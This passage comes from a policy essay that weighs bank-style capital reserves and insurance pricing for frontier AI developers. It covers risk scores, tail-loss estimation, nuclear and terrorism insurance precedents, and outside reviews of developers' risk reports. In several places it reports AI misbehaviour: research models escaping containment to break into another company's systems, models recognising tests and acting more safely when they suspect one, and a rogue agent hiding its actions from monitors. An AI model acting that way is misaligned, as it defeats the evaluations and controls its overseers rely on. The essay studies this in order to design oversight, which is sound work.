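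Mehta applies the scores to a hypothetical Model X, which was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and is used by about 400 researchers inside a large developer. Its autonomy score is 0.70 because it has broad access to tools but may not deploy code by itself. Its reach score is low, at 0.15, but higher than a sealed-off model's because it writes to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products. These figures give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the 5 × 10²⁵ at which the strictest tier starts.

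But the developer has disclosed only some of the model's tool access, so the estimates are uncertain. Autonomy could be as high as 0.85, and reach could be as high as 0.25. The coordinator uses the high figures, which give 6.4 × 10²⁵ and put Model X in the strictest tier. This resembles a bank's margin of conservatism, except that the developer can shrink the margin by disclosing more.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
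|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours and an ARS of at least 0.75. Model X has 588 hours and scores 0.62, because it behaves less well during long tasks. The coordinator therefore suspends its access to the software pipeline until an independent audit, restricts its network connections, bars the developer from giving it more users or tools, and orders an independent evaluation. All the thresholds and weights are placeholders that a pilot would have to replace.

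Mehta's "buffers" consist of tests, audits and limits. They provide no money for victims, so the scheme is closer to direct supervision than to a capital charge. It might still influence a developer that a capital charge would not. If executives care mainly about winning the race, losing their best research agent for a month may bother them more than losing the return on $17.5 billion. For the same reason, they would have more to gain from manipulating the scores.

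The developer's own staff could make up Model X's missing 412 hours by working another 1,373 hours, which would cost less than $0.7 million even at $500 an hour. If the developer instead gave both outside groups full access for the hours they have already worked, the total would rise to 720, and the safety institute could supply the rest in 280 hours. Outsiders with full access would probably find more, but the formula counts hours whether or not testers find anything. Mehta would discount hours spent repeating other people's tests, and says that a heavily tested model is not always a safer one.

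### Rules for surges and for the largest developers

Mehta's version of the countercyclical buffer would tighten when capabilities, rather than credit, grow dangerously fast. Its main trigger, a Capability Surge Index, tracks recent growth in the largest developers' combined ECAR, scores on tests of autonomous work, and any results that cross a preset danger threshold. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but could choose how. Controls would loosen when progress slowed, partly because Mehta thinks rules that only tighten are less likely to survive a change of government. If a single model crossed a danger threshold, the coordinator could tighten that model's controls immediately.

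The index is flawed because ECAR measures autonomy and reach relative to the industry's leader. If a rival released a model twice as autonomous as any before it, Model X's autonomy score would halve, its cautious ECAR would fall from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it would drop out of the strictest tier without having changed. If every developer doubled its models' autonomy at once, no ECAR would change. Mehta presents the moving scale as an advantage because it keeps up with the industry, and the tests of autonomous work would catch some of what it misses. Even so, a fixed scale would be more useful to a supervisor worried about a race between developers. Regulatory discretion could weaken the index further, as the unused US buffer for banks suggests.

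Mehta also proposes a tier of "systemically important AI institutions", like the one for banks. It would cover developers whose capabilities, computing power or links to other businesses would make their failure or compromise dangerous to the whole sector. They would face stricter requirements across all their models. The paper sets no numerical threshold for the tier.

Greg Jensen, a chief investment officer at the hedge fund Bridgewater, argued in a September 2026 interview that the largest holders of computing power should face rules like those for systemically important banks, according to Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen* page. *Computing Power Has Become an Indispensable Basic Resource*, Yang Chen's Chinese report on the interview, gives Jensen's threshold as 5% of US or world computing power and adds that he would consider capping what one company may own. He did not specify a capital requirement.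 The threshold is easy to check, but because it measures ownership, it would cover a cloud company that rents out chips and trains no models, and miss a developer that rents all of its chips.

Other proposals borrow from financial regulation but leave out capital requirements. An article in Lawfare proposes making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them could not pay for, modeled on the funds that cover failed insurers. Another Lawfare article traces several 2026 proposals for a body like the one through which US brokers regulate themselves.

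### Where Mehta thinks the analogy breaks

Mehta lists four differences between banks and AI developers that limit what the framework can copy. Capability does not appear on a balance sheet, so auditors have no accounts to check it against. No market continuously reprices a developer's risk. AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters, whereas credit cycles last years, so supervisors have less time to think. Finally, a central bank can lend to a failing bank in a crisis, but nobody has a comparable tool once a misaligned system is spreading.

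Mehta raises the objection that the scores are "estimates layered on estimates", and that ratios and tiers might look rigorous while giving false assurance. Mehta answers that the framework copies what bank rules do, not their exact form, and that a pilot would test the scores. That is a fair defence of running a pilot, but it doesn't yet justify using the scores to set how much money a company must hold.

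Chatwell relies on investors to enforce his scheme, since a larger reserve would reduce a listed developer's expected earnings and so its share price. Mehta does not think investors would discipline developers this way. They may both be right, because investors can price a reserve of 35% of revenue without knowing anything about the danger that led to it. In that case, the share price would only reflect the supervisor's opinion of the developer, and if the supervisor had misjudged the model, investors would punish or reward the wrong company.

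### Models that earn nothing

If a developer keeps its most capable model for its own research, the model earns no token revenue, so Chatwell's reserve for it is zero. Such models can still harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI models that should have been cut off from the internet broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

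Mehta designed ECAR for in-house models, but it too gives a low score to a sealed-off model. The score is a product, so it is close to zero whenever reach is, however capable the model. Mehta therefore sets a small minimum for the reach of very capable models. With a minimum of 0.01, Model X would score at most 2.6 × 10²⁴ in a sealed environment, about a twentieth of what the strictest tier requires. Keeping it in that tier would take a minimum of about 0.2, which is higher than Mehta's central estimate of the model's reach when it is connected to the software pipeline. A low score is right if the seal holds, but if the seal is the part most likely to fail, the supervisor should score what the model could reach after escaping.

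A reserve could instead depend on what a developer spends. Two recent proposals for other kinds of AI regulation show how the choice of measure determines who is covered. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed mandatory safety tests for companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have either AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion, as Quartz (2026) reported. A company that sold nothing could meet the spending test. A bill in Congress for an AI "kill switch" would not cover that company, because it would apply only to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. However, if a reserve were based on research spending, a developer that did more safety research would have to hold more. If the supervisor exempted safety research, developers would have a reason to classify as much of their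 work as possible as safety research.

### Models with open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run it on their own computers. The developer earns nothing from most of this use and cannot see it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that monitoring such models is often infeasible, and that people with the weights can remove the safeguards, often with very little computing power. A reserve based on revenue is therefore smallest for the models that developers control least.

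The scores do no better for open-weight models unless testers strip out the safeguards first and score what is left. If a model earns an ARS of 0.9 on the day of release and somebody publishes a version that refuses nothing a week later, the 0.9 describes a model that dangerous users will not be using. Mehta wants to spare small and open-source projects heavy compliance costs. This is sensible for a small model, but it would leave a large gap if the open model were among the most capable.

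A developer also cannot recall a model once it has released the weights, so any reserve for that model has to last. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of model legislation from an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, would make a developer strictly liable for five years after the release. The liability covers foreseeable catastrophes caused by the model or modified versions of it, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The summary lists no reserve or bond to pay the claims. If a supervisor required a $2 billion reserve for each model, a developer that released one model a year would hold $10 billion by the fifth year, mostly for models that nobody wanted to pay for any longer. Some developers would respond by keeping their weights private, and people disagree about whether that would be a benefit or a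 loss.

### One model in two settings

A bank might make the same company both a safe, secured loan and a risky, unsecured one. AI developers also offer one model on different terms. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share a base model, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 is for general use and has conservative safeguards. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, in areas such as cybersecurity, and only a small group of partners may use it.

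If Mehta's scores extended to models on sale, ECAR would rate Mythos 5 as the less dangerous of the two, because its reach would be much smaller and its training and autonomy roughly the same. The ECAR formula leaves out safeguards, which would show up only in the ARS, and Mehta does not explain how the coordinator should weigh a good result on one score against a bad result on another. Giving an unrestricted model to a hundred careful partners may well be safer than giving a restricted one to millions of strangers, but a supervisor would want to examine the partners before concluding that.

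Chatwell's percentages could apply to each setting separately. Suppose a developer earns $9 billion from a guarded version of a model, with a 10% reserve rate, and $1 billion from an unrestricted version, with a 35% rate. It needs a reserve of $1.25 billion, and every $1 billion in sales it moves to the guarded version frees $250 million. The developer therefore has a steady reason to add safeguards and choose its customers carefully.

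Separate rates would require the developer to know how customers use the model. A bank knows whether it lent money for a house or a factory, but a developer that sells access to an agent may not know whether a customer has it sorting emails or adjusting the pumps at a waterworks. Whatever the setting, both versions also carry the risk that a thief could steal the weights and have the base model without any of the outer safeguards. A supervisor could cover that shared risk with one charge for the weights and add a further charge for each way of using them.

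### Models that recognise a test

An AI model might behave better because it is being tested, whereas a borrower does not become more likely to repay because a supervisor is checking the bank's estimates. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real use "evaluation awareness", and it could make any reserve that depends on test results too small.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each closed developer's newest model scored higher than that developer's earlier ones. The results show that models can tell tests from real use better than guessing when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

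Reading a model's reasoning for remarks about tests is not a reliable way to find out whether it has noticed that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open-weight models and could distinguish tests from ordinary conversations in each model's internal activity. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions contained no sign that the model had noticed the test. Anthropic likewise says that Mythos 5 has significant awareness of tests and does not always express it.

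Evaluators already struggle with models that recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that the company, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that refused because a frontier model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable. In May, Apollo found the highest rate of test awareness it had yet seen in Meta's Muse Spark.

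Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that in 2025 Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make it less inclined to say it was in a test, and that it then misbehaved more in some cases. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, some of which involved controlling a simulated robot. It found no systematic effect on outcomes overall, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation where the right answer might be to refuse, then carried out the instruction anyway.

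A gap of that size would matter to a reserve. Suppose the safety score were the share of safe episodes, and the pass mark were Mehta's 0.75. DeepSeek's model would pass with 0.76 if it recognised every test, but fail with 0.61 if it recognised none. A supervisor could correct for this by multiplying the 24% failure rate by about 1.6, similar to how the ECB corrects a bank's default estimates. But the 39% failure rate for unrecognised tests may be too low, because it includes any episodes in which the model noticed the test without saying so. The two groups of episodes may also have differed in other ways, such as how obvious the hazard was.

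Developers can also get misleadingly good scores without intending to deceive anyone. In September 2025, Apollo and OpenAI reported that a training method had significantly reduced covert misbehaviour in tests, but that the models' growing ability to recognise the tests made the result harder to interpret. If OpenAI's reserve had depended on those tests, the supervisor would have had to decide whether to grant a discount that even OpenAI could not be sure it had earned.

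Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators who can only question a model from outside are increasingly at a disadvantage. This supports Mehta's decision to give outside evaluators' hours a fifth of the weight of hours worked by evaluators with access to the internals. But the hours still count if the evaluator declines to give an opinion. A better rule would count only hours spent reaching a conclusion that the evaluator is willing to sign.

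Chatwell prefers formal proof, which avoids the problem of evaluation awareness because a proof holds whether or not the model recognises a test. Proof works only where somebody can write down exactly what a correct answer is. That is possible for much of mathematics and some software, but not for a conversation with a suicidal user. A correct output can also be dangerous. For example, a program that breaks into a hospital's network might provably meet its specification. Chatwell accepts that proof is not enough and would combine it with adversarial testing and other evaluations, but evaluation awareness remains a problem for those.

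### A standard calculation for AI

An AI version of the banks' 72.5% output floor would first need a standard calculation. Mehta suggests published tables for autonomy and reach, which any trained evaluator would apply in the same way. Developers would publish the standard ECAR next to their own figure, and outside auditors could check both. The tables would make scores comparable, but they would act as a floor only if another rule limited how far a developer's own figure could fall below the standard one.

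A standard reserve could be a percentage of a developer's revenue or research spending, whichever is larger, as both are hard to disguise. The table applies a 20% rate, the bottom of Chatwell's top band, to three invented developers.

| Developer (figures in $bn) | Revenue | Research spending | Reserve at 20% of revenue | Reserve at 20% of the larger figure | Minimum with a 72.5% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
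| Sells access to a closed model | 10 | 8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| Uses its model only in-house | 0 | 8 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.16 |
| Publishes its weights | 0.5 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.44 |

Under the broader base, the second developer must also hold a reserve, and the third developer's reserve is six times as large. None of these sums depends on a safety test, so a model cannot lower them by behaving well during one. But the floor again reduces the reward for real safety. If the first developer qualified for a 5% rate, its reserve would fall by $0.55 billion instead of $1.5 billion.

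The same tension exists in the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". One of its tests is whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that this test alone would catch any leading model, even one with near-perfect guardrails, and argues that the duties should apply only if the model also poses an actual systemic risk. For a capital floor, testing capabilities alone has some merit, because a supervisor can check them more easily than the quality of a model's guardrails.

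A floor also works only if the developer has a figure of its own for the supervisor to limit, but the best-known developers currently describe their risks in words. In 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. To calculate how much larger Anthropic's reserve should be, a supervisor would need to know what probability "low" stands for and how much harm it refers to.

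## Estimating the chance and cost of rare AI catastrophes

Capital rules for banks and insurers express risk tolerance as a number. Under the Basel formula for loans, a bank needs enough capital to survive all but the worst year in a thousand. Solvency II, the EU's rulebook for insurers, uses the worst year in 200. A supervisor who treated an AI developer the same way would have to estimate the yearly loss that the developer's systems have only a 0.1% or 0.5% chance of exceeding.

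When the main danger is a single rare disaster, a small change in its estimated probability can move the one-in-a-thousand loss from zero to an enormous sum. If a developer's system has a 1% chance each year of doing $200 billion of harm, and can do no other harm, its one-in-a-thousand loss is $200 billion. The loss would be the same if the chance were 0.2%, but it would be zero at 0.09%, because more than 999 years in 1,000 would pass without harm. The whole capital requirement therefore depends on whether the estimated chance is above or below 0.1%.

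The rule would also give the developer no credit for halving the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%, although that prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year. A supervisor could soften the jump by using the average loss across the worst thousandth of years, which is $100 billion if the chance is 0.05%. But this average is $200 billion at both 1% and 0.5%, so the developer would still get no credit for that reduction.

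### Ten years without a catastrophe

Suppose five frontier developers operate for ten years and none of them causes a catastrophe. If each has the same yearly chance *p*, and each year at each developer is an independent trial, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)⁵⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is 5.8%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record is therefore compatible with a yearly chance of up to about 6% for each developer, which would mean a catastrophe somewhere in the industry about one year in four. Supporting a figure of 0.1% would require a clean record of about 3,000 developer-years, or 600 years for five developers.

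Even the 6% upper limit is optimistic. Developers train their models in similar ways, so the models may share the same flaws. In the extreme case, where a catastrophe happens at all five developers in the same year or at none, ten years provide only ten observations and the upper limit is 26%. The models also change, so most of a ten-year record would come from systems much weaker than the latest one. Those systems may have been harmless only because they couldn't do much.

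Statisticians can get a single figure from a clean record only by adding an assumption. If they start by treating every yearly chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely, their average estimate is 1.9%. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to very small and very large chances, leads to about 1% from the same record. Even the lower figure is about ten times the 0.1% that matters for the rule.

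### Extrapolating from small losses

Small losses are more common than catastrophes, so a supervisor might fit a curve to them and extend it. Analysts often use a Pareto curve for losses that vary enormously in size. If a developer has one loss a year of at least $1 million, the chance that it exceeds *x* million dollars is

(1 ÷ *x*)^α

The tail exponent, α, sets how quickly large losses become rare. A lower exponent means a fatter tail.

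| | α = 1.5 | α = 1 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss exceeded in half of all years | $1.6m | $2m | $2.7m |
| Loss exceeded one year in 10 | $4.6m | $10m | $27m |
| Loss exceeded one year in 200 | $34m | $200m | $1.9bn |
| Loss exceeded one year in 1,000 | $100m | $1bn | $19bn |

The three developers would look much alike in an ordinary year, yet their one-in-a-thousand losses differ by a factor of about 190. Ten years of data would do little to distinguish them. If ten yearly losses gave a best estimate of 1 for the exponent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.48 to 1.71, and the one-in-a-thousand loss could be anywhere from $57 million to $1.8 trillion. A hundred yearly losses would narrow the range for that loss to between $310 million and $4.9 billion.

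Expected harm is no easier to estimate when the tail is this fat. With an exponent of 1 or less, the Pareto curve has an infinite average. Real losses have some upper limit, which makes the average finite, but its value depends on the limit the analyst picks. At an exponent of 0.7, raising the limit from $100 billion to $1 trillion doubles the average yearly loss from about $100 million to about $200 million.

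These ranges also assume that small and large losses follow the same curve. That is doubtful for AI, because refunds to customers misled by a chatbot are a poor guide to the damage a thief could do with a stolen model.

### Why regulators gave up on operational-risk models

Banks have already tried to estimate one-in-a-thousand losses from fraud, failed systems and other operational risks. Basel II offered three methods. The two simpler ones used gross income as a stand-in for risk, as the consultancy Aptivaa explains, and one required the bank to measure it separately for each line of business. The third, the Advanced Measurement Approach, had each bank build its own model.

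In a typical model, the bank sorted its past losses by type and added other banks' losses, because its own records contained few large ones. It fitted one curve to the number of losses in a year and another to their size. It then drew repeatedly from both curves to simulate, say, a million years, and took the annual loss that only 1,000 of those years exceeded.

Even the pooled records had too few huge losses for banks to estimate the shape of the tail reliably. Banks therefore asked managers and experts to imagine events that had not happened, such as a trader hiding enormous bets, and to estimate how often each might occur and what it would cost. Some banks added these scenarios to the data as if they were real losses, while others used them to adjust the fitted curve. Banks also had to consider the quality of their controls.

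The capital requirement could depend heavily on the scenarios. If managers thought a $2 billion trading fraud would happen once in 500 years, the bank's one-in-a-thousand-year loss was at least $2 billion, but if they thought it would happen once in 2,000 years, that loss could be far lower. Even managers who didn't want to reduce the requirement had little basis for choosing between those frequencies.

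Euromoney's *What is operational risk and how was it addressed?* notes that this approach required more judgment from banks than the other two, and so more oversight from supervisors. The Basel Committee told banks to "avoid arbitrary decisions" when they combined kinds of evidence, but there was no single standard for combining them. Two banks with similar businesses could therefore arrive at very different requirements, and a supervisor could not easily show that either was wrong.

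*Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, described the Basel Committee's plan to abandon operational risk models as a surprise response to frequent criticism. The Committee's secretary general, Bill Coen, said that views on the models largely converged. Several banking associations also supported the withdrawal. The Committee published its proposal in March 2016. According to the insurance broker Marsh, the proposal aimed to make banks' capital requirements easier to compare and simpler to calculate.

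The replacement involves no modelling. The law firm Shearman & Sterling explains that it draws on a bank's financial statements instead. In the final version of December 2017, the capital requirement is

*B* × ln[*e* − 1 + (15*L* ÷ *B*)^0.8]

*B* depends on the size of the business, measured by its average income from interest, services and trading over three years. It is 12% of the first €1 billion of that average, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. *L* is the bank's average yearly operational loss over the past ten years.

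A bank with €2 billion of such income has a *B* of €270 million. If it loses €18 million in an average year, its capital requirement is also €270 million. If its losses double, it needs €335 million, and if it has had no losses, it needs €146 million. A formula like this would give a developer with no recorded losses a 46% reduction, although ten years without losses provide almost no evidence about its chance of a catastrophe. If the bank with no losses then lost €1 billion in one year, its requirement would rise to about €470 million, but only after the loss.

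Countries may leave past losses out of the calculation, according to ORX, an association through which banks pool data on operational losses. The EU and the UK have both done so, which makes the requirement equal to *B*. The UK's version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *UK Basel 3.1*, a guide by the consultancy Katalysys. A supervisor who set AI reserves as a flat share of revenue would similarly leave out past losses.

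A year after the proposal, some specialists complained that the Committee had sacrificed the simplicity, comparability and risk sensitivity it had promised, Risk.net reported in *U-turn on SMA comparability sparks anger*. According to *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*, banks planned to reuse their operational risk models for Pillar 2, where a supervisor can weigh a model's result against other evidence.

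This is a discouraging precedent for AI. Banks had long records of their own losses, access to other banks' records and a decade of practice, and their regulators still decided not to use the models to set minimum requirements. An AI supervisor would start with much less data and experience.

### What insurers have managed to price

Insurers sell cover against disasters that have rarely or never happened, and some of their prices have held up well. Trout reviews their record on four kinds of catastrophe and concludes that they price competently when they know a danger exists, even if its frequency and cost are uncertain, but fail badly when they haven't thought of the danger.

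Nuclear power is the most encouraging case. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool that dozens of insurance companies formed in the 1950s, inspects each reactor and adds a surcharge to the premium if it finds weaknesses. These surcharges correlate with the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. A 1981 study inferred from the premiums that insurers were assuming serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. The latest official estimate at the time was once in 20,000. In 1992 the Commission reviewed the accidents that had actually occurred, and the insurers' figure proved more accurate.

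This shows that a market can correct an overconfident official estimate, but insurers had some advantages. The official study dated from 1975, whereas the 1981 study came two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Insurers also add a margin for uncertainty and profit, so their high figure may have reflected caution as well as knowledge. And policy limits capped their losses, so they never had to estimate the full cost of a meltdown.

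Trout judges cyber insurance prices by the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Insurers typically aim for 40–60%. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused $3 billion in insured losses, yet the industry's ratio that year was only 32.4%. Among insurers that write the most complex policies, only the worst-hit 5% had ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017. Trout attributes the jump in ratios in 2020 and 2021 mainly to the pandemic, when criminals exploited the sudden move to working from home.

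The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, is less impressed with the cyber insurance market. Its *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026) describes more than $14 billion in premiums but also persistent gaps in cover, volatile prices and disappointing underwriting. Both accounts can be true, because insurers can make money on cyber risk as a whole by excluding the catastrophes they fear most. Trout also acknowledges that a good overall loss ratio is little evidence that insurers charge each customer correctly. The excluded catastrophes and the differences between customers are what matter for a capital charge on AI.

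Covid-19 is an unusually clear example of the difference between risks insurers had foreseen and risks they had not. Life insurers already included pandemics in their models and coped fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and courts ruled that clauses some of them thought excluded pandemics did not.

Insurers did worse at pricing terrorism. Before September 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism cover in commercial policies at no extra charge, even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks then caused $32.5 billion in insured losses, and at Chicago's O'Hare airport the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Insurers now use terrorism models that they consider very uncertain but better than nothing.

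Some AI dangers are widely recognized, such as attacks on power grids and help with biological weapons. Insurers have told Trout that a few might offer a developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for a yearly premium of about 6–10% of the policy limit. If the whole premium went on claims and every claim used up the limit, that would imply a payout every 10 to 17 years. Much of the price presumably reflects fear of the unknown, and the cover is for losses far below $200 billion.

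### A yearly exercise in imagining losses

Any list of dangers is incomplete, and *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts cannot assign probabilities to catastrophes they have not thought of. It also argues that people tend to assume the future will be no worse than the past. The paper proposes generating detailed scenarios, then having underwriters estimate what they would cost.

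The US government already does something like this for terrorism. Every year the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office describes an attack and asks insurers what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a cargo plane full of fuel over data centres in Virginia while others use malware to disable a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the crash site, the buildings affected and how soon the cloud service recovers. Insurers estimate the losses, from property damage to disability claims, and work out how much they and the government would each pay.

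Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) want the government to run a similar exercise for AI. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part in the terrorism exercise since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. By one estimate, more than 700 took part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in the Lloyd's of London insurance market's scenario exercise in 2023. The government spends $4 million to $7 million a year running the whole terrorism insurance programme.

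The strongest argument from Carpenter and his co-authors is that the cost of a disaster often has little to do with who or what caused it. A hospital without power loses about the same whether criminals, a storm or an AI agent cut the supply, so insurers can use what they already know about such losses. Losses in one modelled attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion. Carpenter and his co-authors also expect underwriters to moderate the more extreme scenarios, and point out that in late 2001 many people thought terrorism was uninsurable.

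They concede that an AI catastrophe might be global and might set off others, which would make its cost much harder to estimate than that of a single plane crash. The exercise also starts from losses that insurers would cover, which can be a small part of the total. September 11 caused about $80 billion in damage, and insurers paid for roughly two-fifths of it.

The exercise's main limitation is that it estimates what a disaster would cost but not how likely it is. It could provide a better figure than the invented $200 billion in the example, but the supervisor would still have to find a replacement for the 1% probability.

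### Putting probabilities on AI harm

Expert opinion is one source of probabilities. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. The estimates of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, have varied widely over time. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as calling a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years reasonable, and as saying in April 2024 that the risk was more than 50%.

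Spread evenly over 20 years, a 10% risk is about 0.5% a year. Hinton gave no period for his second figure, 50%, but over the same 20 years it would be about 3.4% a year, so one expert's estimates differ by a factor of more than six. All of them are well above 0.1% a year, so a one-in-a-thousand rule would require enough money to cover human extinction, which has no price. The estimates also refer to AI in general, so a supervisor would have to decide how much of the risk to attribute to each developer.

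Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that such numbers suggest an expertise that does not exist. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. This is a sound reason not to use Hubinger's 10% to set a reserve. But a supervisor who refuses to use any probability leaves the risk out of the calculation, which has the same effect on the reserve as assuming the risk is zero.

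A fault tree breaks a disaster into steps that people can judge separately. The 1975 nuclear study did this by combining the chances that individual pumps, valves and operators would fail. For a rogue AI agent, the steps might be that the model has a harmful aim, the model acts on that aim, monitoring misses the action, and nobody stops the damage in time. If each step has a 10% chance given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000.

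Small uncertainties about each step compound into a large uncertainty about the result. If the chance of each step could be anywhere from 3% to 30%, the overall chance could range from about one in 1.2 million to one in 120. The steps may also be linked. A model that can hide its aims from the people who trained it can probably hide its actions from a monitor. If the first step made the other three almost certain, the overall chance would be close to 10%.

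Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar argument but expresses likelihoods in words. It calls severe misalignment that is both pervasive and undetected "very unlikely" in its models, and says that the resulting catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Suppose "somewhat likely" means 60%. The chance of unmitigated harm would then be 2% if "very unlikely" means 5%, but 0.08% if it means 0.2%. Under the one-in-a-thousand rule, the first reading could require a reserve for the whole catastrophe, while the second could require none.

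### What METR could check

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, tested how far an outsider can verify Anthropic's "low" grade for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with the grade, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk.

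The distinction matters for a capital charge because if a model is safe only because it is weak, the risk estimate no longer applies when a stronger one arrives, perhaps a few months later. A developer could also lose its low risk grade without becoming any less careful.

The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Unpublished examples in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can evidently find weaknesses even with limited access, but a low reserve would require them to show that no serious weakness remains, which is much harder.

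Better access has not solved this problem so far. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October 2026, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), used extensive private data to examine the risk that AI speeds up AI research dangerously. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If a higher reserve had depended on that threshold, Anthropic and METR could have disagreed about whether the reserve was due, even with the same evidence.

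METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the private evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that METR and Anthropic researchers were both very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. A supervisor with legal powers could see such evidence without publishing it, as bank supervisors do, but the evidence would be no easier to interpret.

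Mistakes can also surface late. A blog post on the Anthropic document, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company revised an earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks after finding a gap in one of its automated safety filters that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. A reserve based on the original assessment would have been too small for those eleven months.

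Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks access alone would not let outsiders verify developers' safety, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and developers don't make standardised claims that an auditor could prove false. Cotra therefore worries that plans for outside verification are premature.

### Ranking developers and sizing a buffer

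A supervisor may not need to know the absolute probability of a catastrophe to decide which developer should pay more. Nuclear insurers could tell a well-run reactor from a badly run one even when neither had melted down. For AI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If one evaluator asked every developer the same questions and had equal access to each, a supervisor could use the answers to rank the developers. Unequal access would distort the ranking, because the most open developer would reveal the most faults.

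Ranking developers correctly by risk doesn't show how much their charges should differ. In the $200 billion example, a developer that takes the $0.6 billion precaution ranks as safer whether the chance of disaster is the assumed 1% or only 0.1%. But at 0.1%, the precaution would prevent only $0.1 billion of expected harm a year, so a discount that persuaded the developer to take it would leave society $0.5 billion a year worse off.

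Cruder measures could still be useful. Trout expects AI insurers to base premiums largely on things they can easily check, such as the size of a developer's operations and the industries that use its products. Such premiums would give developers little reason to take more care with each model, but they could discourage developers from deploying models too widely or too fast, which Trout considers a large part of the problem.

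A purely relative charge also doesn't respond to changes in the industry's overall risk. Suppose a supervisor fixes the industry's total reserve at $50 billion and divides it according to each developer's rank. If every developer became ten times as dangerous, none would have to hold more. To set the total, the supervisor needs some estimate of how much harm the industry could do.

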